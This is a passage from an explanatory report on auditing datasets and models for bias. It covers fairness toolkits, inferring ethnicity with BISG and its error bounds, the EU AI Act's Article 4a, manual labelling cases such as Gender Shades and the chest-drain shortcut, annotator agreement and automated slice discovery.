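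The newest version of Aequitas on PyPI is 1.0.0, released on 30 January 2024 according to Snyk's *aequitas*, a page on a software security site. That version added tools for experimenting with methods of reducing bias, which *Aequitas Flow* (2024) describes as an extension of the original audit toolkit. The What-If Tool has gone the longest without a release. Its latest came out on 12 October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*.

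This matters less for bias measurement than it might seem, because a competent programmer can write either formula in a few lines and the formulas do not go out of date. The software around them does become outdated. The documentation of AI Fairness 360 lists support for Python 3.8 to 3.11, and newer versions of Python have since come out. Researchers have also built replacements. *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*, the website of the EU-funded MAMMOth project, which ended in October 2025, offers FairBench, a library that combines many measures across several attributes, and MAI-BIAS, an interface for investigating a model's fairness. These tools make it easier to compare many attributes at once, but somebody still has to record the attributes.

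### What auditors use and what they ask for

These toolkits belong to a much larger collection of audit software and guidance. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They counted checklists, databases and written principles as tools, and sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they support.

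Standards were the largest category, with 184 tools, of which 75 were statements of principle or similar documents. Another 116 tools analysed a model's performance, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Only 43 helped to discover harms. These counts come from the paper's text, and its summary table gives slightly higher counts of 194, 126 and 45. In both cases, the categories add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

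Fewer than 43 tools are available for finding a bias in a dataset, because the study also counts community education, lists of deployed systems that might deserve an audit, and databases of incidents as "harms discovery". An auditor can learn from an incident database that hiring tools have penalised women before. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that such databases mostly record harm after it has occurred, often from second-hand reports, and may not go far into its causes. They give an auditor ideas about where to look in a new dataset, but no way to search it.

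The researchers looked mainly for English-language tools and finished collecting them in September 2023, so the catalogue leaves out more recent methods that use language models. The interviews show that much of an audit happens before anyone opens a toolkit. One government auditor said that "90% of the work" was working out what the tables and columns meant, and the catalogue contained no tool for this. Auditors also said that it was no longer feasible to analyse the largest datasets manually, a problem Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski raised in their survey.

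Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360 but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, Law, Du and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, and 10 said that automated detection of biases would be useful. One said that known biases were easy to deal with, but "typically, we just don't know." Two others said they usually relied on a hunch and their knowledge of the field to decide what to check.

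The 10 out of 11 figure is weak evidence of widespread demand, because the interviewers recruited through personal contacts at one company and people have little reason to turn down a free, hypothetical tool. The practitioners' accounts of their own work are more informative. Seven described models that did badly on groups with no connection to discrimination, such as hobbyist rather than professional users of a product. A toolkit that checks only sex and ethnicity would have missed these failures. Nine wanted software that would trace a bias to its cause in the training data, which cannot be done by comparing two selection rates.

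### When the group column is missing

Five of the 11 practitioners had trouble getting group labels. One built a model that turned videos of people into 3D images, and nobody had recorded the people's skin colour. Another could have bought demographic data about customers but worried about their privacy. His team had also spot-checked data from two suppliers and found much of it wrong. Lenders and Calders, who reviewed other interview studies, also report that auditors often have no information about gender or race.

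The best way to learn people's ethnicity, religion or disability is usually to ask them, because they know how they identify. But many do not answer, as the gaps in the pymetrics records suggest. Missing answers can distort a measured disparity even if both groups are equally willing to respond. Suppose the company sends its questionnaire after the decision, and half of the selected applicants answer but only a quarter of the rejected ones. Among those who answer, the model appears to have selected 67% of group A (150 of 225) and 46% of group B (60 of 130). That gives an impact ratio of 0.69, but the ratio for all applicants is 0.6. Asking everyone when they apply avoids this problem.

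Observers can label people who never answered, for example by judging skin tone in photographs. Their labels record how someone looks to others, so they may be better than self-reported labels for checking whether a recruiter or a camera reacts to appearance, but worse for questions about identity. Observers also disagree and make mistakes, and random mistakes make a biased model look fairer than it is. If observers put a random 10% of each group into the wrong one, the hiring model's measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 16, because each labelled group now contains some members of the other.

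The remaining option is to infer the label from attributes already on file. This needs no questionnaire or photographs, so it scales to millions of records, but its errors are harder to predict.

### Guessing ethnicity from a surname and an address

The best-known method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It is common in US lending, where the law generally bars lenders from asking about race for credit other than mortgages. BISG starts with the ethnic make-up of everyone in the census who has a given surname, and then updates it according to where the person lives. For ethnic group r, surname s and neighbourhood n, Bayes' rule gives:

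P(r | s, n) = P(r | s) × P(n | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(n | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. P(n | r) is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in the neighbourhood. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to one. An invented applicant shows how it works:

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Residents of the neighbourhood per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
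|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Black | 30% | 12 | 3.6 | 69% |
| Other | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 8% |

This applicant is probably white, judging by surname alone. Black people are six times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, so adding the address changes that conclusion. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each group. It also assumes that applicants resemble the census population, which may be false for a job that requires a particular degree.

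The simpler way to use these probabilities is to give each person the most likely label and treat it as fact. An auditor can instead weight each person by the probabilities, counting this applicant as 0.69 of a Black applicant, 0.23 of a white applicant and 0.08 of an applicant from another group. Both methods can give wrong results, as a simplified case shows, with two groups and only addresses to infer them from. Suppose 1,000 applicants live in the East, 800 from group B and 200 from group A, and another 1,000 live in the West, 200 from group B and 800 from group A.

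| How the model selects | True gap | Gap using the most likely label | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in the East, 50% in the West, whatever the group | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| 30% of group B, 50% of group A, wherever they live | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |

When the model selects by neighbourhood, using the most likely label exaggerates the disparity, because it counts everyone in the East as group B and misses the 200 members of B in the West, who do better. When the model selects by group, both methods understate the disparity. Weighting understates it more because it divides each neighbourhood's results between the groups according to their size, as if the model treated neighbours alike.

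Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the error of the weighted method exactly. For a group g, with Z for the proxy, which here is the neighbourhood:

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1{G = g}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(G = g)

The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than their neighbours. In the second row of the table, it is −0.032 for group B in both neighbourhoods. B makes up half of all applicants, so the method overestimates B's selection rate by 0.032 / 0.5 = 0.064, giving 36.4% instead of the true 30%. If members of the group do as well as their neighbours, the covariance is zero and weighting gives the right answer.

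The researchers also tested both methods on US mortgage applications that recorded the applicants' race. Using the most likely label generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the confidence they required before assigning a label. Weighting tended to understate it. A lender that wants to look fair could therefore report a smaller disparity just by changing its method.

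More applicants would not solve the problem. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) show in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that proxies and outcomes together generally cannot determine the true disparity. In the first row of the table, the auditor sees only that the model selected 300 people in the East and 500 in the West. Only 200 members of group A live in the East, so at least 100 of the people selected there must belong to group B, and all 300 might. In the West, between 0 and 200 of the people selected might belong to group B. The selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50% for group B, and correspondingly from 70% down to 30% for group A. The gap could be anything from 60 points in favour of A to 20 points in favour of B.

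An honest auditor would report that range, even though it looks useless. Better proxies narrow it. If each neighbourhood were 98% one group, the gap would have to lie between 16 and 24 points in favour of A. BISG is generally more reliable the more strongly surname and address indicate a person's ethnicity. It also requires a table that links the proxy to the group. The US census supplies one for ethnicity, but no comparable table exists for many other attributes, such as disability.

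### What Article 4a of the AI Act permits

European law restricts the more direct route of collecting the labels. The EU's data protection rules treat ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not on the list. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed special-category data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

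The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must also meet all of these conditions:

- It could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations see the data.
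- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a creates no general duty to look for bias, and this is explicit in the text for organisations newly covered by the exception. Providers of high-risk systems have such a duty under Article 10. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new article may give companies a clearer route to testing for discrimination in recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

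Some of the conditions fit poorly with good auditing. The ban on access by other parties may make it difficult to give the labels to an outside auditor. Deleting the data protects people, but it has to be collected again for a later check, and the pymetrics models show why later checks matter. The requirement of strict necessity makes it easier to investigate a bias that somebody already suspects than to look for others. A company can explain why it needs ethnicity data to follow up a complaint about ethnic bias, but it would struggle to justify collecting data on religion, health and sexual orientation in case one of them matters.

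Privacy advocates can object that any such exception is dangerous. A database of applicants' religion or ethnicity can leak, and future managers can misuse it. The people most at risk would often be those the audit is supposed to protect. The practitioner who declined to buy customer data said it was "kind of dangerous to have it". Written safeguards do not stop a breach, but a company can avoid leaking the data by never collecting it.

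According to the regulation's preamble, detecting and correcting bias is itself a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The labels are also needed in practice, because without them a company can still discriminate through proxies such as postcodes, but nobody can measure the result. BISG is a poor solution to the dilemma because it also assigns people an ethnicity, without asking them and often wrongly.

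The reply is strongest for small, temporary samples. If a model selects around 40% of applicants, labels for about 100 people from each group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points. Detecting a five-point gap with the same probability takes about 1,500 people from each group. A company could ask that many volunteers which group they belong to, run the comparison and delete the answers, without keeping a permanent record of everyone who applies. But volunteers may differ from other applicants, and fewer than 100 people from a small minority may ever apply.

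## How people find bias by labelling and inspecting data

Fairness toolkits need a column that records the attribute being checked for bias. If the dataset doesn't have one, people can create it by looking at the data and writing down what they see. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski called this manual work the only available option. It is slow, and annotators bring their own biases to it, but it has led to some of the best-known discoveries of bias in AI.

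### From a sample to a finding

Suppose a clinic has 100,000 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,000 show cancer, and wants to know whether anything besides the lesions distinguishes the cancer photographs from the rest. It can't inspect them all. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 cancers, so if 5% of the cancer photographs had a distinguishing mark, the reviewers would see it about three times and could easily dismiss it. If they instead sampled 1,500 cancer photographs and 1,500 others, they could expect to see the mark 75 times.

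The team then looks through a few hundred photographs without a checklist and notes anything that seems odd. Most discoveries happen at this step, and they depend on who is looking. A dermatologist might notice that a surgeon has drawn on the skin around some lesions, and a photographer might notice that the lighting differs.

The team uses these notes to write a codebook, a set of rules for what annotators should mark and how they should decide doubtful cases. If rulers are on the list, for example, the codebook needs a rule for whether half a ruler at the edge of the picture counts. A codebook makes the labels more consistent, but it also narrows annotators' attention to what is already on the list. A free-text field for anything else unusual helps with this.

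At least two people should label the photographs independently and without seeing the diagnosis, because someone who knows a lesion is cancerous may examine its photograph more closely. Suppose 10% of the photographs in each class contain a faint mark, and the annotators spot 90% of them on cancer photographs but only 60% on benign ones. They would report the mark on 9% of cancers and 6% of benign lesions, a difference that comes entirely from the labelling.

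Once the team has checked that its annotators agree well enough, it compares the classes. If rulers appear in 300 of the 1,500 cancer photographs and 75 of the 1,500 benign ones, the rates are 20% and 5%, and a model could use rulers as a shortcut. The team can also check whether a trained model misses more cancers when there is no ruler. The sample overstates how common rulers are overall, because cancers make up a much larger share of it than of the full collection. Rulers appear in 12.5% of the sample but would appear in only about 5.3% of the 100,000 photographs.

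Finally, the team returns to the errors that rulers don't explain. If the model classifies a benign lesion without a ruler as cancerous with high confidence, something else may have caused the error. The team can compare a few dozen such images, add anything the images have in common to the codebook and label the sample again.

### Checking agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 photographs for whether a ruler is visible:

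| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Ana: no** | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 photographs, but they would agree on many even if they were guessing. Ana says yes 30% of the time and Ben 40%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the photographs and no to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which makes 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

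κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for rare features. Suppose two annotators check 100 photographs for a mark. Both see it on one photograph, only the first sees it on two others, only the second sees it on another two, and neither sees it on the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of the photographs, but their kappa is only 0.31 because they disagree on four of the five where at least one of them saw the mark.

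The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not. Ben said yes 15 times when Ana said no, but the reverse happened only five times. If each of the 20 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Ben probably has a looser idea of what counts as a ruler, and the team can fix that by improving the codebook.

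In *From Reflection to Repair*, a review of tools for documenting datasets (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), for example, three of the researchers screened random samples of 20 publications for relevance and discussed their decisions after each round. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and then to 1.0, after which one person screened the rest alone. Twenty items is a small test, though, because reviewers who agree on 90% of items in the long run would still agree on all twenty about 12% of the time.

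A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two annotators who both overlook the same faint mark agree perfectly about it.

### Faces, slurs and chest drains

The best-known manual audit concerns software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that such software worked worse on darker skin, partly because default camera settings suit lighter skin. Existing test sets did not record skin type, so one of the two researchers labelled two sets by hand, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. About 80% of the people in one set and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so even a high score on these sets would reveal little about how well the software worked on darker skin.

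The researchers built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers then ran three commercial services on the photographs and calculated the share of each group that each service misclassified:

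| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates, which were between 6% and 12%, hid most of the differences between groups. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because it would have suggested that Face++ had a general problem with dark skin. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but it made almost no errors on darker-skinned men.

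One alternative explanation was that the European parliaments had published better photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The study needed little labelling. At ten seconds a face, one person could label all 1,270 in about three and a half hours. The difficult part was deciding to record skin type and gender together.

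Sometimes the bias is in the labels. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University had scraped from the internet. They found that it used racist and misogynistic slurs as categories for pictures of people. Nearly 2,000 images carried one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The dataset had existed for more than a decade, and Birhane writes in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) that nobody had audited it before.

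The slurs came from WordNet, a database of English words. The dataset's creators used 53,464 WordNet nouns to download the images, as Fox News reported in *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). At ten seconds a noun, one person could have read the whole list in about 150 hours. Looking at all 79.3 million images at the same rate would have taken about 220,000 hours, so it makes sense to inspect a dataset's categories before its contents.

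Removing the bad categories would not have removed every offensive image. The creators permanently withdrew the dataset in mid-2020. In a note reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they explained that the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so people often could not tell what they showed. Manual inspection, "even if feasible", could not guarantee that every offensive image was gone.

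ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet, but its creators chose to repair it. They judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people to be offensive or sensitive, and announced the removal of the 600,040 images in them. Even a thorough review of categories misses problem images within acceptable categories. Prabhu and Birhane ran existing models over a widely used part of ImageNet to estimate which images contained people, their age and gender, and how sexual the content was. Five categories of swimwear, underwear and skirts stood out. People then inspected the images the models had flagged and confirmed that 62 were pornographic or showed women in voyeuristic or otherwise intrusive shots. The models were only accurate enough to narrow the search, since one counted 101,070 people in the images and another counted 132,201.

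Checking medical images took more expertise. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through about 700 images from two public X-ray datasets, according to AuntMinnie's *Study*. In the chest X-ray dataset, where software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, a positive label was usually 10% to 30% less likely to be correct than the documentation stated.

Some labels were misleading without being plainly wrong. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that most images labelled as pneumothorax showed a chest drain, so doctors had already found and treated the problem. The model they tested did far worse on images without a drain, where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

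Suppose that of 100 X-rays showing a pneumothorax, 80 also show a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 20 do not. A model detects the pneumothorax in 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. Its overall detection rate is 86%, but it misses half of the untreated patients.

A later study, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), supports the explanation that models use the drain as a shortcut. It found that a model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present. This held in two datasets, for men and women, and for patients with and without the condition. Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, so the comparison is strong evidence but not proof.

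Drains are easy to label once someone thinks to do it. RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019), a data page from a radiology society, describes how eight radiologists labelled the same 500 chest X-rays. Their agreement varied by class but was high for both pneumothorax and "support devices", a category that includes tubes. The datasets had no column for drains, so comparisons by recorded attribute could not detect them. Such comparisons are the standard approach in medicine, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

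Researchers have since become more careful with these labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a second dataset, in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax by hand. It also gives each demographic group the same mix of diagnoses, so that a gap between groups cannot arise just because one group has more of the difficult cases.

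### Sony's benchmark of people who agreed to take part

Most of the people in these image datasets never agreed to be in them, and strangers guessed their attributes. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative they built at Sony AI to test models for bias. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

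The participants consented in writing and received at least the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony then tries to replace the images with similar ones. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and most other attributes, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. Professional annotators labelled features that an observer can judge consistently, such as the outline of a body or the direction of a head.

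This level of detail lets researchers look for the reason behind a gap. One face-detection model, RetinaFace, did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she". Statistical analysis linked part of the gap to images with no visible hair. The researchers inspected these images and saw that the men were often bald, while the women usually wore close-fitting headwear that left a clear outline around the face. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly. A developer who knows this can fix the problem more directly than by collecting more photographs of older people.

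The annotations also helped explain why two benchmarks gave opposite results. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. For one model, Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, they found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that pose and obstruction caused much of the apparent skin-tone effect, although a real difference would also be harder to detect in this smaller set of images.

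Even so, dividing the dataset by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together leaves many groups with few images. There are 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine images. The researchers compared only the groups with at least ten people, which probably excluded more than half.

Careful collection is also expensive. The researchers bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and discarded nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because of poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs that someone had submitted pictures of another person. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per image kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project. At the same prices, buying as many usable images as ImageNet has, 14 million, would cost around $420 million in payments to suppliers alone.

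Consent also changes what the data look like. People in FHIBE tend to be in the middle of the picture and close to the camera, and many models did better on it than on images scraped from the web. A model could therefore pass on FHIBE and still fail on people who are far away or partly hidden. Removing suspicious images also introduced a small bias, because it excluded a disproportionate number of older and lighter-skinned people.

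### How much people can inspect

One person labelling every image in ImageNet once, at ten seconds an image, would need about 39,000 hours, or nineteen years of full-time work. If annotators earn $15 an hour, two independent passes cost roughly $1.2 million. A large company could afford that for one attribute, but the cost grows with every attribute it adds. Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, consider labelling the Open Images dataset completely. With about 20,000 categories and 10 million images, people would have to make 200 billion judgements, which would take nearly 28,000 years of full-time work at one second each.

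Datasets of this size therefore have incomplete labels, and a missing label doesn't mean that the thing is missing from the picture. This rules out the usual comparisons between groups. Bäuerle and colleagues instead use a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two labels appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

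Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is −1 when two labels never appear together, 0 when they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always appear together. Suppose that among 10,000 photographs, 4,000 carry the label "man", 4,000 "woman" and 200 "drill". By chance, "drill" would appear on 80 photographs of men and 80 of women. If it appears on 160 photographs of men and 40 of women, the nPMI is 0.17 for men and −0.13 for women. But the measure can't distinguish between a dataset in which men hold more drills and one in which annotators are more likely to label a drill when a man is holding it.

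The experts who worked with Bäuerle and colleagues usually put these numbers in a spreadsheet with one row for each label, sorted it and skimmed thousands of rows. Bäuerle's team built a visual tool that speeds up this search, but a person still reads the results.

Sampling is the other way to reduce the work. If a feature appears on a share p of the images, the probability of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n images is:

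1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A person needs to inspect about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing a feature that appears in one image in 1,000. For other rare features, the number needed is roughly three divided by the proportion of images that have the feature. This number hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Inspecting 3,000 images takes a little over eight hours, so one person can do a reasonable first search of a huge dataset in about a day.

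The formula assumes that the annotator recognises the feature every time. If people overlook it half the time, they need about 6,000 images. They may also need to see it several times before they suspect a pattern, since a single white smudge looks like an accident. A 95% chance of seeing it at least five times requires about 9,150 images, or 25 hours. Language models can now do much of the labelling while people check a sample, so covering more images takes less work, but somebody still has to decide what to ask the models for.

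### When annotators disagree

*Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to build a test for bias towards New Zealand's ethnic groups. Most existing tests reflect American society. The researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, openings to complete, such as "The Māori person worked as", and collected 285 texts. Three annotators labelled each text's attitude towards the person as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three chose the same label for only 96 texts, or 34%.

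The annotators disagreed despite having a lot in common. All were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree and knowledge of language models, and one was Māori. One text they disagreed on described a Pākehā (a New Zealander of European descent) as "a very nice person" and then mentioned that the family had been in contact with the police.

Part of the problem was the codebook, which defined positive and negative attitudes and gave a couple of examples but did not specify whether someone's job counts as evidence of either. Annotators who label a text positive because someone in it is a doctor, or negative because someone in it is a janitor, are recording their own views of those jobs. A better rule would have removed some of these disagreements, but not all, because people reasonably differ about what a mention of the police implies.

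Discarding the disputed texts would also have been risky. The annotators agreed that 41 texts were negative, and 25 of these mentioned crime. Testing only on such clear cases would reveal little about subtle bias, which people are most likely to disagree about.

Labels for toxic comments raise the same problem, because people in the group a comment mentions may recognise an insult that others miss, or friendly slang that others take for an insult. Suppose only a fifth of annotators know that a certain phrase is an insult. If three random annotators vote on each comment, a majority will recognise the insult only about 10% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to less than 6%. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the result worse, because the vote then matches the pool's majority opinion more often.

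People also disagree about skin tone, although it seems more objective. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided labels for race because skin colour varies widely among people of the same race and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. The six-type scale they used instead is also biased, because three types cover people whom others would perceive as white, leaving only three for most of the world. Someone judging from a photograph can be off by one type, so they merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". Confusing types I and II then doesn't change a person's group, but confusing III and IV still does. They kept such borderline cases rare by choosing countries where most people's skin is near one end of the scale or the other.

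Skin tone can't stand in for ancestry either. On FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups when they combined the two than when they used only one.

Disagreement between annotators can be error or useful information, depending on whether the question has an answer independent of people's reactions. A chest drain is either in the picture or not, so if annotators disagree about it, someone has made a mistake, which a majority vote or a more expert annotator can usually correct. But whether a comment is insulting depends at least partly on how people take it. If 30% of readers find it insulting, replacing all the readers' answers with the single label "not insulting" loses that finding.

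Disagreement between annotators often mixes noise with systematic differences, but an auditor can partly separate them. The auditor can ask the same people to label the same items again a few weeks later and count how often they contradict themselves. Those contradictions are mostly noise. If people stick to their answers but differ from one another, the auditor can check whether the answers vary with the annotators' age, ethnicity or employer. In FHIBE's quality checks, attribute labels matched more than 80% of the time between annotators at the same supplier, but only 70% of the time across suppliers. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from differences in how the suppliers trained or instructed people, which the researchers would have missed if they had used only one supplier.

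Auditors can keep every annotator's answer and combine them later if they need a single label. This addresses the strongest argument for treating disagreement as noise, which is practical: a model needs one label to train on, and a company has to decide whether to remove a comment. If auditors keep only the majority vote, they can't recover the individual answers. Xiang and colleagues released the separate answers where several people had labelled the same thing, along with an anonymous identifier for each annotator and any demographic details the annotator chose to share. When a checker disagreed with what participants had reported about their visible features, such as eye colour, the researchers kept both answers.

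### Writing the inspection down

Dataset documentation records what annotators learn, much of which would otherwise be lost. It is usually a questionnaire that the dataset's creators fill in, with a name such as "datasheet" or "data card". It covers where the data came from, who labelled them, known problems and what the dataset is suitable for. The datasheet for *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a collection of human judgements about faces, warns later users that its annotators were demographically unbalanced and that their judgements may not hold for other people.

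Good documentation could also help people find a bias that the creators missed. For example, a datasheet for the mammograms with the white pixels could have recorded that the cancer images came from a wider range of years. Prabhu and Birhane suggest an "audit card" that reports the results of an inspection. The one they filled in for ImageNet gives the estimated number of people in the images and their average age by sex.

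But most datasets have little or no documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a study of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, which found that the most popular datasets usually had a completed card, but the vast majority of datasets did not. The cards described the structure of the data in much more detail than its social context, which is where many biases come from.

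To find out why, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications about documentation tools. They identified four patterns that may discourage people from using them:

- The tools' creators praise transparency and accountability but are vague about what documentation achieves in practice.
- They design general tools around their own needs and pay little attention to the people who would use them.
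- They rarely deal with the question of who will do the work, and even automated tools create some.
- They leave it for later to fit the tools into companies' existing systems and rules.

These patterns come from how researchers describe their tools, so they suggest reasons for low adoption but don't prove them. The reasons are plausible, because an engineer might spend a week on a datasheet that mostly benefits strangers who use the dataset later. The review therefore recommends that institutions take responsibility for documentation instead of leaving it to individuals. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already requires documentation with submissions, and that a California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data.

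People who are required to fill in a datasheet may give empty answers, and even an honest datasheet goes out of date. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that the meaning of labels can change as social norms do, so a category that seemed acceptable when someone wrote the datasheet may later need review.

### Naming a pattern and judging whether it matters

Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, examined 100 papers on reducing bias in AI and concluded that people are always involved in some way, both as a source of bias and as part of the solution. They excluded papers that only proposed ways to detect bias, so their review doesn't show whether software could detect bias alone. The cases above give more specific reasons why detection has needed people.

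Somebody has to recognise what a group of errors has in common. The FHIBE analysis could identify "no visible hair" because the dataset already had a column for it, but people had to look at the pictures to see that baldness and headwear had different effects. Oakden-Rayner needed medical training to distinguish a chest drain from the other lines in an image and to know that it means treatment has begun.

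Someone also has to decide whether the pattern is a problem. Bäuerle and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches the label "high income" to men more often than to women. The same outputs may be acceptable if the purpose is to document how unequal incomes are, but not if the model is used to decide who sees an advertisement for a well-paid job.

Deciding whether a performance gap matters can also take medical judgement. *Hidden Stratification* also reports uneven performance across subgroups of arm and hand X-rays, one of which showed degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter much to patients, because the disease is rarely a surprise and rarely urgent, unlike a collapsed lung, which can kill if untreated.

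## Searching automatically for subgroups on which a model fails

Oakden-Rayner found the chest drains by looking through X-rays until a pattern stood out. Software can do part of this work by comparing a model's errors across thousands of subsets of the data, without anyone having to suspect a particular subset beforehand. Researchers call this slice discovery. In a table, the search can only use recorded attributes. Images and text often come without any, so the software has to group similar items itself, and a person or another model then has to work out what each group has in common.

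### Searching combinations of attributes

Suppose the hiring company's table has ten attributes with four possible values each, such as four levels of education and four bands of experience. An auditor wants to check every subgroup defined by up to three attributes, such as applicants with a foreign degree, less than two years' experience and a gap in their CV. The number of subgroups grows quickly:

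| Attributes combined | Choices of attributes | Choices of values | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Two | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| Three | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| **Total** | | | **8,440** |

Combinations of up to ten attributes would give nearly 9.8 million subgroups, most of them empty in a table of 10,000 applicants.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a program that finds the worst subgroups without checking them all. It starts from a table and a measure of how wrong the model was on each row, and gives every subgroup S a score:

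score = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the subgroup, ē is the average error overall, n is the number of rows in the table and |S| is the number in the subgroup. The first term raises the score of subgroups with a high error, the second lowers the score of small subgroups, and α sets the balance between them. The whole table scores 0, and the program returns the subgroups with the highest scores above 0.

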